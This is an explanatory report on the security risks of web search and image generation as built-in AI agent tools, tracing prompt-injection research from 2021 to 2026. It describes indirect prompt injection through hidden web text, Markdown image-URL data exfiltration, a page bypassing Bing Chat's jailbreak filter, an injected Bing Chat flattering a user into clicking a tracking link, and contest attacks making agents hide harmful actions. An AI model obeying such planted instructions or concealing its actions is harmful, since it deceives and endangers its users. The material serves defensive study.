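# Web search and image generation as built-in tools of AI agents, and the security risks they bring

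## How an agent searches the web and generates a picture

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps: it chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again until it has an answer. The model only produces text, so it needs other software, called tools, to look up a fact or draw a picture. OpenAI, xAI and other companies now run both web search and image generation for their customers, and an agent can use one after the other within a single request. These tools bring two kinds of risk. Search results contain text and images from strangers, some of whom want to mislead or hijack the agent, and a generated picture can make a false claim look like an official notice.

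Suppose an office manager asks an agent for a lobby poster with today's train times on the morning of a transit strike. The model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next step. At first, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the company logo she attached. It does not include today's train times, which also cannot be in the model's training data because that data ends well before today. So the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies what it should do. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

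### Tools that the provider runs

Developers can write a tool themselves, such as a function that looks up an order in the company's database, or they can use a built-in tool, which the model's provider hosts and runs. OpenAI's built-in tools include web search, file search and image generation, and a developer turns one on by adding an entry to the request.

Whether a developer can check a tool call before it runs depends on who hosts the tool. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now named SpaceXSI in its documentation, describes the cycle in its *Overview* of tools, updated in October 2026. The model analyses the request and then either calls a tool or gives a final answer. If it calls a built-in tool, the provider's servers execute the call, the result goes into the context, and the cycle starts again. If it calls a function that the developer wrote, the run pauses and xAI hands the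 call back for the developer's own code to execute. That code can refuse an odd-looking call or show it to a person first. A built-in tool runs without this pause, so the developer sees what the agent searched for in the record returned afterwards.

The model also decides whether to search at all, which means only that its output at some step does or does not contain a tool call. OpenAI says a model with search switched on will typically use it when a request needs information from after the end of its training data. Search is optional by default, so an agent could skip it and fill the poster with times from an old timetable. A developer can make search compulsory, but the model still chooses which queries to send and which pages to open.

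### One search call

In late November 2026, OpenAI's documentation of its search tool listed three actions. `search` sends a query, `open_page` opens a page, and `find_in_page` searches within a page. The last two work with reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they answer. On the morning of the strike, an agent might search for the city's reduced timetable, open the transit operator's notice and look for the right line. If the notice is out of date, the agent can search again with better terms. Long research can take several minutes. Each action adds an entry to the output, and the entry for a search usually includes the query.

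A developer has only loose control over how much outside text a search brings in. One setting can be low, medium or high, but it doesn't set an exact amount of text or number of sources. The search tool is limited to a context of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), about the length of a novel, even if the model could otherwise handle more.

The answer includes links to the pages it cites, and OpenAI requires developers to display these links prominently and make them clickable. A separate field, `sources`, lists every address the model consulted. This list is often longer than the list of citations, and it also shows when the tool used outside data feeds for sport, weather or finance. A page can influence an answer without being cited, so a user who clicks every link may still miss a harmful page that appears only in `sources`.

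Search can also return images, with short captions where available, if the developer asks for them. OpenAI's tool returns the images separately from the written answer, and the developer's application has to extract them. xAI's *Web Search* documentation describes two settings. One lets the model inspect images it finds while browsing web pages. The other runs an image search, adds the results to the model's context, and lets the model embed them in its answer as links to the outside sites that host them. With either setting, the model takes in images from strangers as well as text. For the poster, that could be a photograph of a notice taped to a station door, with no indication of who put the notice there.

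By default OpenAI's tool has live access to the web; a developer can restrict it to stored copies or to chosen sites.

### One image call

With the image tool, the main model handles the conversation and decides when to generate a picture, and a separate image model makes it. OpenAI's guide of early December 2026 lists the current image models as gpt-image-2.5-sunburst, for precise editing, and gpt-image-2.5-flare, for quick everyday work.

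The main model rewrites the user's request before sending it to the image model, and OpenAI returns the new version to the developer in a field called `revised_prompt`. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt adds that the animals are "cute and friendly" and the style is warm. Such additions hardly matter for that picture, but the rewriting matters more for a poster about a strike, because the main model also copies train times from a web page it has just read into the prompt, along with its description of the layout and colours.

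The call can include pictures as well as words. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* page, a developer can supply pictures as references to uploaded files or as encoded data, and the tool can also edit a picture that is already in the conversation. The model chooses whether to generate a new picture or edit an existing one unless the developer specifies which. OpenAI's guide also describes a setting for how much the image model plans before it renders, and recommends trying the higher levels for dense text and complex layouts.

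The image tool returns the picture itself, encoded in base64 as a long string of ordinary characters. The application decodes the string and saves the file, so it can display the poster without contacting an outside website. If the answer instead embeds a link to an image found by search, that image has to be loaded from someone else's server each time it appears. The poster stays in the conversation, so the manager can ask for a larger heading and the model will edit the version it already made.

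xAI's tool works in much the same way. According to xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, updated in August 2026, the model writes the image prompt and picks the shape of the picture, and it can generate an image and then edit it within one request. The developer has no setting for size and has to ask for a shape in words. The documentation includes an example very close to the strike poster: the model finds out by web search who won the most recent football World Cup, then makes a celebratory poster for that team. The output lists a search call, a written answer with citations and an image call, in that order.

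Microsoft leaves more of the setup to the developer. As of May 2026, *イメージ生成ツールを使用する (プレビュー)*, a Japanese-language guide to the preview version of the tool in Microsoft's Foundry service, had developers set up two models in the same project, one to coordinate and one to generate the picture. The tool again returns the picture in base64. At all three companies, the coordinating model sits between the user and the image model, so anything that has influenced the coordinating model can also reach the image model.

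### The strike poster, step by step

The table follows the manager's request from start to finish. "Leaves" means that information goes outside the context, and the entries show who receives it. The provider's servers handle every step.

| Step | What enters the context | What leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager makes her request | Her words, the logo, the developer's instructions | Nothing to outsiders |
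| The agent sends a search query | Nothing yet | The query, and perhaps a rough location, to search companies |
| Results arrive | Titles, extracts, addresses and possibly pictures, mostly by strangers | Nothing |
| The agent opens a page | The page's text, possibly with parts that no visitor sees | The page's address, to the site that hosts it, if the tool fetches the page live |
| The agent looks for the line within the page | More text from the same page | Nothing new to outsiders |
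| The agent calls the image tool | Nothing yet | The rewritten prompt and the logo, to the provider's image model |
| The picture comes back | The poster, with whatever times the prompt contained | Nothing |
| The agent answers | Nothing | Text, links and poster to the manager; a request to an outside site if she clicks a link or her screen loads an outside picture |

A search query can send personal information to outside companies. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page for its consumer chatbot, explains that ChatGPT may estimate a user's general location from their IP address and rewrite a question about nearby restaurants to name San Francisco. It may share that general location with outside search companies. If the memory feature is on, it may also draw on details from earlier conversations. ChatGPT does not share the IP address or any account information. For the business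 version, OpenAI also removes user, account and device identifiers from what it sends to Microsoft's Bing and other data providers. These protections don't cover the text of the query, so if the model includes a person's name, the search provider receives it.

Such leaks can happen without an attacker. According to OpenAI documentation cited in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, ChatGPT can use information from connected apps, such as a mailbox, to inform its web searches. A research run often lasts more than ten minutes, and nobody watches each query.

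The manager's screen shows the answer with links to its sources, but she prints only the poster. Her colleagues in the lobby see a neat timetable under the company logo, and they can't tell from it whether the 8:10 train comes from the transit operator or from a comment under a news story.

### Why a web page can give orders

Current models cannot reliably treat everything from a search as information and never as an instruction, though doing so would be an obvious remedy. A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Labels in the sequence mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these parts different authority. The trained model tends to respect these differences, but some wording can override that tendency, whether by design or by accident.

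In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can stop this completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs the contents of the field as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they process commands and contents in the same way. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can trick into using its powers on their behalf. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly says that the usual precautions (markers around outside text, role labels and written warnings)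 help but "do not create a hard security boundary".

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied what goes wrong inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role label a piece of text carried. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When text that sounded like a user's request was labelled as tool output, the probes still identified it mainly as user text, which means the model's internal activity reflected how the text sounded more than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

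No one knows yet whether this can be fixed. David C thinks there is a good chance it never will be, at least not in the way programmers fixed SQL injection. The finding by Ye and colleagues offers a little hope, because researchers might be able to train models against a fault they can measure, but the same researchers argue that present defences mostly memorise known attacks. The 2026 survey lists other directions, including separate software that determines which content may authorise an action. For now, anyone who builds an agent has to assume that the pages it reads can steer it.

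### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting an attacker's instructions into the model's context, where the model follows them. In the direct form, as the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man defines it, the attacker types the instructions into the chat or input field. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in outside content, such as a web page, a document or an e-mail, so that an agent that reads the content will follow them. A direct attack on the strike poster would require access to the manager's conversation, while an indirect one requires only planting instructions on a page that the agent is likely to open.

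Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. He says many developers confuse the two and then dismiss prompt injection as merely an embarrassment for the AI company. In indirect prompt injection, the victim is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language model applications.

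Planted instructions already exist on the ordinary web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,300 instances on about 11,700 pages. Those pages are a tiny share of the web, and not all the instructions are malicious, since some site owners only want to keep AI systems from using their content. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so if the office manager opened such a page, she would probably find nothing unusual.

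An attacker may have aims other than stealing data. In its plain-language account of the problem, OpenAI gives the example of an agent that researches a holiday and comes across harmful instructions in a comment or review. The attacker might be trying to make the agent recommend the wrong listing, or to steal the user's credit card details.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's article is best known for its warning that private data can be stolen from an agent that combines access to that data, exposure to untrusted content (material that neither the user, the developer nor the provider wrote) and a way to send information out. Untrusted content includes images as well as text. A web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link for the user to click can be enough to send information out, because each can carry information in its address. Security engineers use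 the term data exfiltration for sending private information from the agent's context to an outsider.

When the agent makes the simple version of the strike poster, it fully meets two of the conditions, because it reads pages written by strangers and sends out queries and page requests. It has little worth stealing, only a rough location, a logo and perhaps a few remembered facts about the manager. If the manager connects it to the staff calendar and her mailbox, so that the poster can feature the lines her colleagues will need today, it meets the third condition too. An instruction on a page about the strike could then lead the agent to look up something in the mailbox and put it into its next search. OpenAI warns its customers about this pattern, using the example of a sales agent that reads customer records and also searches the web. In that example, a malicious page causes the agent to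 include a customer's record in a query. The company adds that no automated filter can catch every such attack.

The private data can also leak through the image tool, though this route is clumsy. Anything the model writes into the prompt can appear as text on the poster, which hangs in a lobby. A manager who reads the poster before printing it would catch the leak, but she has no similar chance to catch a search query, because the agent sends it in the middle of the run.

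Willison advises users never to combine all three conditions in one agent. He scorns products that advertise a 95% detection rate, since an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. His evidence supports him, at least up to mid-2025. He lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and says that vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which the data left, without making the model immune to the instructions.

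His test covers theft, but the most likely harm to the people in the lobby is a false departure time on the poster. An attacker can cause that with untrusted content alone, without private data or a way to send anything out.

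## 2021 to mid-2025: from separate browsing and drawing features to built-in tools

OpenAI first built web search and image generation as separate features. It trained a language model to search the web in 2021 and connected ChatGPT to an image model in 2023. Developers could not switch on both as built-in tools until May 2025. By then, researchers had spent two years showing that a web page could take control of a chatbot, and that even a chatbot limited to reading the web can send data out.

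### WebGPT learns to browse

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the part of the page it had reached and a few other details. It had to respond with one command from a fixed list, such as sending a query to Bing, following a link, looking for a phrase on the page or scrolling. Software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was all the model had in its context for the next step. The actions in OpenAI's current search tool closely resemble these commands, though a current agent keeps earlier results in its context.

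One command saved a quotation with its page title and site name. When the model stopped browsing or reached the limit of 100 actions, it received the question and the saved quotations and used them to write its answer. Nakano and colleagues required the quotations so that people could rate the answers, since a rater can check whether a quoted passage supports a claim much faster than they can research the claim from scratch.

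GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so people recorded about 6,000 browsing sessions for it to imitate. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used most of the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a one-point lead gives a chance of about 73%. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to those of a version that only imitated the recorded sessions 68% of the time.

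They also preferred its answers 56% of the time to answers people had written using the same browser, and 69% of the time to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied the questions. WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. These scores beat GPT-3's but fell short of human performance. WebGPT sometimes relied on very poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

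OpenAI warned in its announcement that citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors. It also expected more capable models to pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly reflect the evidence.

Nakano and colleagues considered the risk of giving WebGPT live web access to be very low, because the model could only send queries and follow existing links. They worried more about later models. One that could fill in forms, for example, might edit Wikipedia to create a respectable source for its own answer. Their discussion of web access doesn't cover what a page's author might do to the model. The omission was understandable for a research prototype that few people outside OpenAI could use, but the question became urgent as soon as the public got chatbots with search.

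### Bing Chat and ChatGPT plug-ins

Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023. It never published the full design, but *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the main parts. A customised GPT-4 turned the conversation into search queries, Bing ran them, and the chatbot wrote an answer with citations. Bing Chat could also read whatever page the user had open, through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser.

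OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). To offer one, a company wrote a description of its service, which ChatGPT placed in the context so that the model could call the service when it seemed useful. The first twelve partners included Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Two other plug-ins, a web browser and a tool for running code, came closest to today's built-in tools because OpenAI hosted them itself.

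OpenAI restricted the browser plug-in to GET requests, the kind that a browser normally uses to fetch a page. This ruled out submitting forms and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some kinds of risk. The browser ran on a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems, took its results from Bing and showed the user which sites it had visited. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection attacks, send fraudulent e-mails and get around safety restrictions. The company responded by limiting risky behaviour and releasing the plug-ins gradually.

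Two months later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could steal a ChatGPT user's e-mail. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration of data theft through plug-ins that he had seen. One plug-in fetched Rehberger's page, and instructions on the page led ChatGPT to read e-mail through a second plug-in and send the contents to an outside address. The plug-ins met all three conditions in Willison's later warning only in combination, so a separate review of each could have missed the danger.

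### The first study of indirect prompt injection

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and were the first to study the problem systematically. They built mock applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling e-mail and keeping notes. The tools returned only prepared content, so the tests never touched a real website or mailbox. They also attacked Bing Chat itself, without planting anything on the public web, by putting instructions in an invisible part of a page on their own computer and opening the page beside the Edge sidebar.

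The planted instructions worked, and in most cases they kept affecting the model for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft had put a filter on what users typed, so Bing Chat would end a chat if the user entered a known jailbreak. Similar text on a web page bypassed the filter, and Bing Chat followed it.

In one session, a tester playing a journalist asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. It answered and then began asking friendly questions about the journalist's work. Once it had the journalist's name, it urged the journalist to click a link containing that name. The planted text specified only the goal of persuading the user without arousing suspicion, and the model came up with the topics and the flattery. An attacker therefore needs much less skill than someone who has to script each step of a fraud.

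In tests closer to the strike poster example with its false departure time, Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results. They also found that it might run further searches to support a planted claim, so a user who asked for proof could receive links to real pages chosen to support something false. In a mock e-mail application, the model forwarded the planted instructions to people in the user's address book. In another test, it saved the instructions in its notes and followed them again in a new session.

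The study shows through individual demonstrations that these attacks were possible in early 2023, but it gives no success rates. Instructions hidden in software packages could influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but they worked much less well inside larger projects. Greshake and colleagues concluded that effective defences were lacking.

### The remote-image leak

Rehberger also found a way to get data out of a chatbot without using plug-ins. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that can include a picture by giving its web address. To display the picture, the user's browser contacts the server at that address without the user clicking anything. Whoever runs the server can then see the whole address, including any private information the model has put in it. Restricting the chatbot's own browsing tool doesn't prevent this, because the request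 comes from the user's browser.

In *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger described an attack through a comment or advertisement on a page that the user was reading in Edge. The attack made Bing Chat send out a secret from elsewhere on the page and a summary of the conversation. Rehberger delayed the leak by a couple of exchanges to show how completely an attacker could control the chatbot. He reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. As far as he could tell from outside, Microsoft had limited the chat window to loading images from a few of its own domains.

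OpenAI took much longer. Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko independently discovered the same weakness in ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. OpenAI received a report in early April but took no visible action until December. The Chaos Computer Club's programme entry for Rehberger's talk that month, *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*, also lists Anthropic's Claude as vulnerable. It says that Microsoft and Anthropic had fixed the problem, while OpenAI had decided not to.

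OpenAI released a fix shortly before the talk. ChatGPT's web version began checking each image address with an OpenAI server and loading the image only if the server classified it as safe. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, another post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported that the check stopped his original attack but still let through enough requests to a server he controlled to send out a two-letter message. The iPhone app had no such check. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't published its rules for which addresses were safe, so outsiders couldn't test them properly.

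Microsoft's fix was simpler and easier for outsiders to inspect, but it let the chatbot load pictures only from Microsoft's domains, so the chatbot couldn't show a photograph directly from a news site. OpenAI kept that ability and accepted some leakage. Neither fix made the model less likely to obey instructions on a web page.

### DALL·E 3, where the chatbot writes the prompt

In October 2023, OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. The user described a picture in conversation, GPT-4 wrote a prompt, and DALL·E 3 drew the picture from it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company tuned GPT-4 to turn vague requests into detailed prompts, because these gave better pictures.

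The rewriting was also a safety measure. GPT-4 removed the names of public figures, replaced branded objects with generic ones and described people more specifically. The Decoder, in *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, called this a stealth moderation system. OpenAI had described the practice in its system card, so "stealth" is a little harsh, but a user could easily receive a picture of something she hadn't asked for without knowing why.

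OpenAI had reasons to do more than refuse bad requests. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 pictures contained public figures, sometimes when the user hadn't named one. People in the pictures also tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI told GPT-4 to specify more varied people when the user left these traits open. This sometimes led GPT-4 to add people to scenes that didn't call for any, or to give human features to things that weren't human.

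Having another model rewrite each prompt a second time would have brought the prompts closer to OpenAI's guidelines on describing people. On an internal scale, tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, and adding the second rewrite raised the score to as much as 77.1. These scores are useful only for comparing set-ups. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone because the extra step would have slowed the product down.

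At first, ChatGPT users had to choose browsing or DALL·E from a menu. OpenAI merged these modes in November 2023, so a single conversation could include both a web search and a picture. From then on, text from a stranger's web page could affect the prompt for a picture. OpenAI's checks in this period were mainly meant to stop users from making forbidden pictures. They looked for nudity, violence or a politician's face, so they would not catch a picture that gave a wrong train time.

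### Hidden text in ChatGPT search

OpenAI launched a search feature in ChatGPT at the end of October 2024, initially for paying customers. In December, the Guardian tested it with a fake website made to look like a page of camera reviews. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that ChatGPT's assessment of the camera followed the fake reviews. But when the page also contained hidden text asking for a favourable verdict, ChatGPT gave one even though the visible reviews were negative.

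A shopper who checked the source would have found a page that contradicted the answer, with nothing visible to explain why. The attack was also commercially realistic, since a seller could gain from it without stealing any data. But the test was small, and the Guardian asked ChatGPT to summarise pages the newspaper had prepared, so the test didn't show how easily such a page would come up in an ordinary search.

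In *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), the security company Tenable reported that an attacker could design a site for a likely query, get Bing to index it and affect ChatGPT's answers. Tenable sent OpenAI the full details on 30 December 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report two weeks later but had not fixed the problem when Tenable published on 24 March 2025. Tenable rated its severity as medium. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the Guardian consulted, saw a high risk that people would build sites purely to manipulate chatbots, and thought that OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

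### Search becomes a built-in tool

While that report was still open, OpenAI began offering search to developers through the Responses API, released on 11 March 2025. The API lets developers' software send requests to OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's newest developer API brings search capabilities to AI agents* (2025) reported that the API would eventually replace the older Assistants API. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* lists web search, file search and computer use as the API's first built-in tools, and explains that one request could now involve several tools and several turns by the model. Developers no longer had to connect a search engine themselves, so many more products could read the open web.

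The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents* reports that the search tool scored 90% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with GPT-4o and 88% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Those are good scores for looking up facts that honest pages state clearly, but they don't measure how the tool handles pages written to mislead.

Other companies offered similar tools around the same time. In October 2024, Google had introduced Grounding with Google Search for developers using its Gemini models. It lets Gemini base an answer on Google's search results and link to them. Anthropic added web search to its developer interface in May 2025. Its model Claude decides when to search and can run several searches in a row, and developers can allow or block particular sites.

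### Why GPT-4o's pictures raised new risks

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the Responses API came out, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a picture that fits a prompt. The new generator was part of GPT-4o and was autoregressive, so it produced a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) said that the generator could draw on the model's general knowledge, the conversation so far and the user's uploaded pictures. It also said that the generator could handle 10 to 20 objects in a scene, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

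OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) named three abilities that created risks beyond those of DALL·E: transforming existing pictures, making pictures that looked like photographs, and following detailed instructions, including instructions to add text and diagrams. Without controls, GPT-4o might alter a photograph in a way that harmed the person shown, or draw instructions for making a weapon. Legible text matters most for the strike poster, because a false timetable is more likely to mislead people in the lobby if its numbers are clear than if they are garbled.

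OpenAI also relaxed its rule against depicting public figures. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses, but it still tried to block pictures that broke its other rules.

ChatGPT still started image generation with a tool call, so OpenAI could place checks before and after it. The chat model could refuse to make the call. If it made the call, classifiers examined the text and images in the request. Further checks, including a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, examined the finished image. The table shows how the system performed with only the checks on requests and finished images, and with the chat model's refusals added.

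| Test prompts | Unsafe output avoided | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers trying to break the rules | 95.5%, rising to 97.1% with refusals | 94.1%, falling to 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | 96.9%, rising to 97.5% | 89.9%, falling to 83.0% |
| Text prompts based on realistic situations | 92.9%, rising to 93.2% | 99.6%, falling to 99.3% |

On the human testers' prompts, refusals by the chat model cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled the number of acceptable requests wrongly refused. On the realistic prompts, refusals made almost no difference, and nearly 7% of results were still unsafe. All three sets tested whether the system stopped people from getting pictures that broke OpenAI's rules. The office manager asks for an honest poster in acceptable words, so these figures don't measure how well the system protects her from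 a page with false times.

### Search and drawing in one request

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that could call tools while working through a problem. They could search several times before answering, which helps with hard questions because later searches can look for evidence to fill gaps or resolve contradictions in earlier results. Calling tools repeatedly also gives a malicious page more chances to do damage, since its text can influence every tool call made after the model reads it.

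OpenAI brought this ability to the Responses API on 21 May 2025 and added image generation as a built-in tool the same day. According to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), the tool used gpt-image-1, the company's latest image model. Developers could show users a preview while the image was being generated, and users could ask for changes over several turns. At first, o3 was the only reasoning model that supported the tool. With it, a developer could build an agent that researched train times and drew the poster in one request.

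Two other features added that day together made it easier to build an agent that meets all of Willison's conditions and works unattended. Developers could connect a model to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to data and software. The first services included PayPal, HubSpot and Zapier, so an agent that searched the web could also have access to payments or customer records. A new background mode let long tasks run for several minutes without keeping the connection open.

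OpenAI has since retired many of the early products, including plug-ins, and Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in late 2023. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 left OpenAI's developer interface on 12 May 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page, which recommended gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1-mini as replacements. OpenAI later scheduled gpt-image-1-mini for shutdown on 1 December 2026. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT Images would replace the last DALL·E option in ChatGPT. The search versions of GPT-4o from March 2025 had a shutdown date of 23 July 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, but web search continued as a built-in tool for newer models.

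OpenAI kept more of the safety design. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a successor to GPT-4o's image generator, traces OpenAI's current image and text classifiers back to the GPT-4o launch.

### Codex gets internet access

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can do more damage than a chatbot because it runs commands and changes files. When OpenAI launched the cloud version, each task ran in an isolated container, in effect a separate computer, with no network access. Developers found this too restrictive because programs often depend on packages from the internet, and the agent couldn't fetch one that the developer had forgotten to install beforehand.

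OpenAI added internet access to Codex in June 2025 and left it off by default. Developers who turned it on could choose which sites the agent could reach. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison thought the approach sensible but warned that any of the 71 domains on the ready-made list of common sites for software packages might offer a way to send data out. He also approved of OpenAI's advice to allow only requests that normally fetch information. That advice is worth following, but the remote-image leak had already shown that such a request can carry private data in its address, so the choice of sites matters more than the type of request.

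In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) explains that web search and network access in the local version of Codex give attackers more ways to target it. Codex might find malicious instructions in websites, documentation or search results, as well as in the code a user gives it. A successful attack could leak the user's code, insert a hidden weakness into it or delete files.

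OpenAI trained the model to ignore such instructions and tested it with attacks planted in coding tasks. GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of them, the same share as its predecessor, codex-1. OpenAI's examples are fairly mild, such as trying to make the agent stop work or end with a particular word. An attacker after a company's code would probably word the instructions more carefully. Willison's objection to products that advertise a 95% detection rate also applies to this figure.

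OpenAI therefore combined training with limits on what the agent could do. On Mac and Linux, the local version of Codex ran commands in a sandbox that blocked network access and changes to files outside the current project. If a command failed there, the user could approve running it with full access. Cloud users could decide for each project which sites, if any, the agent could contact. OpenAI has since given Codex separate modes for web search. The sandbox could contain an attack that the model failed to ignore, as long as the user didn't approve a harmful command.

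## Mid-2025 to 2026: tests of instructions planted in web pages and images

The early attacks on Bing Chat and ChatGPT showed that a web page could take over an agent, but most were published without a success rate. From mid-2025, when search had become an ordinary feature of agents, researchers ran such attacks hundreds or thousands of times and counted how often they worked. The published rates range from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what each team counted as success.

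### Stealing a company secret through web search

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It could search a company's internal documents, which held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, and fetch text from outside websites. The user asked it to summarise a blog post that looked like an extract from Wikipedia but contained hidden instructions to find the secret and send it to an outside server. The researchers ran this server and counted an attempt as successful only if the secret reached it.

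The team used 89 attack templates in 12 versions each, one original and 11 reworded or disguised, for 1,068 attempts per model. The 28 models had no protection beyond their own training. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, followed by Inception's Mercury at 29.1% and a large Qwen model at 28.3%. More than half of the models leaked it in less than 5% of attempts, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never did.

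Several of the most successful attack templates had been public since at least 2023. The original versions worked better than the disguised ones, probably because a disguise also makes the instructions harder for the model to follow. Disguises mainly help an attacker get past a separate filter, which this agent didn't have.

Bigger models were not reliably safer. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) leaked the secret more than three times as often as one with 33 billion. Rall and colleagues attribute the differences to each company's safety training. They credit OpenAI's good results to training on examples with conflicting instructions, which teaches the model to prioritize the developer and the user over anything in a tool result.

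The researchers sent the agent straight to the poisoned page, but a real attacker would first have to get that page into the agent's search results. On the other hand, they tried each version only once, and a real attacker can keep trying. A model could also score zero without resisting the attack, because the leak required several correct tool calls in a row. A small model such as Amazon's Nova Micro may have failed to complete them.

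### A public contest to hijack agents

Fixed templates show little about what a skilled person can do by watching an agent's responses and adjusting the attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has run public competitions to find out. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, held in March and April 2025, which covered 22 models and allowed both direct and indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later contest, which allowed only indirect attacks and also required attackers to make the agent hide what it had done.

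The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who attacked 13 models without knowing which was which. In each scenario the agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting e-mail, fixing code or working on a booking website, and the contestant controlled one piece of outside content. In one example, the contestant had to write a marketing e-mail that made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which would cause the user to miss the deadline.

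In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final answer concealed it. Concealment matters because people rarely read the log of an agent's tool calls. If the answer and the poster both seemed normal, the office manager would have no reason to investigate.

Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks had the highest success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and the lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

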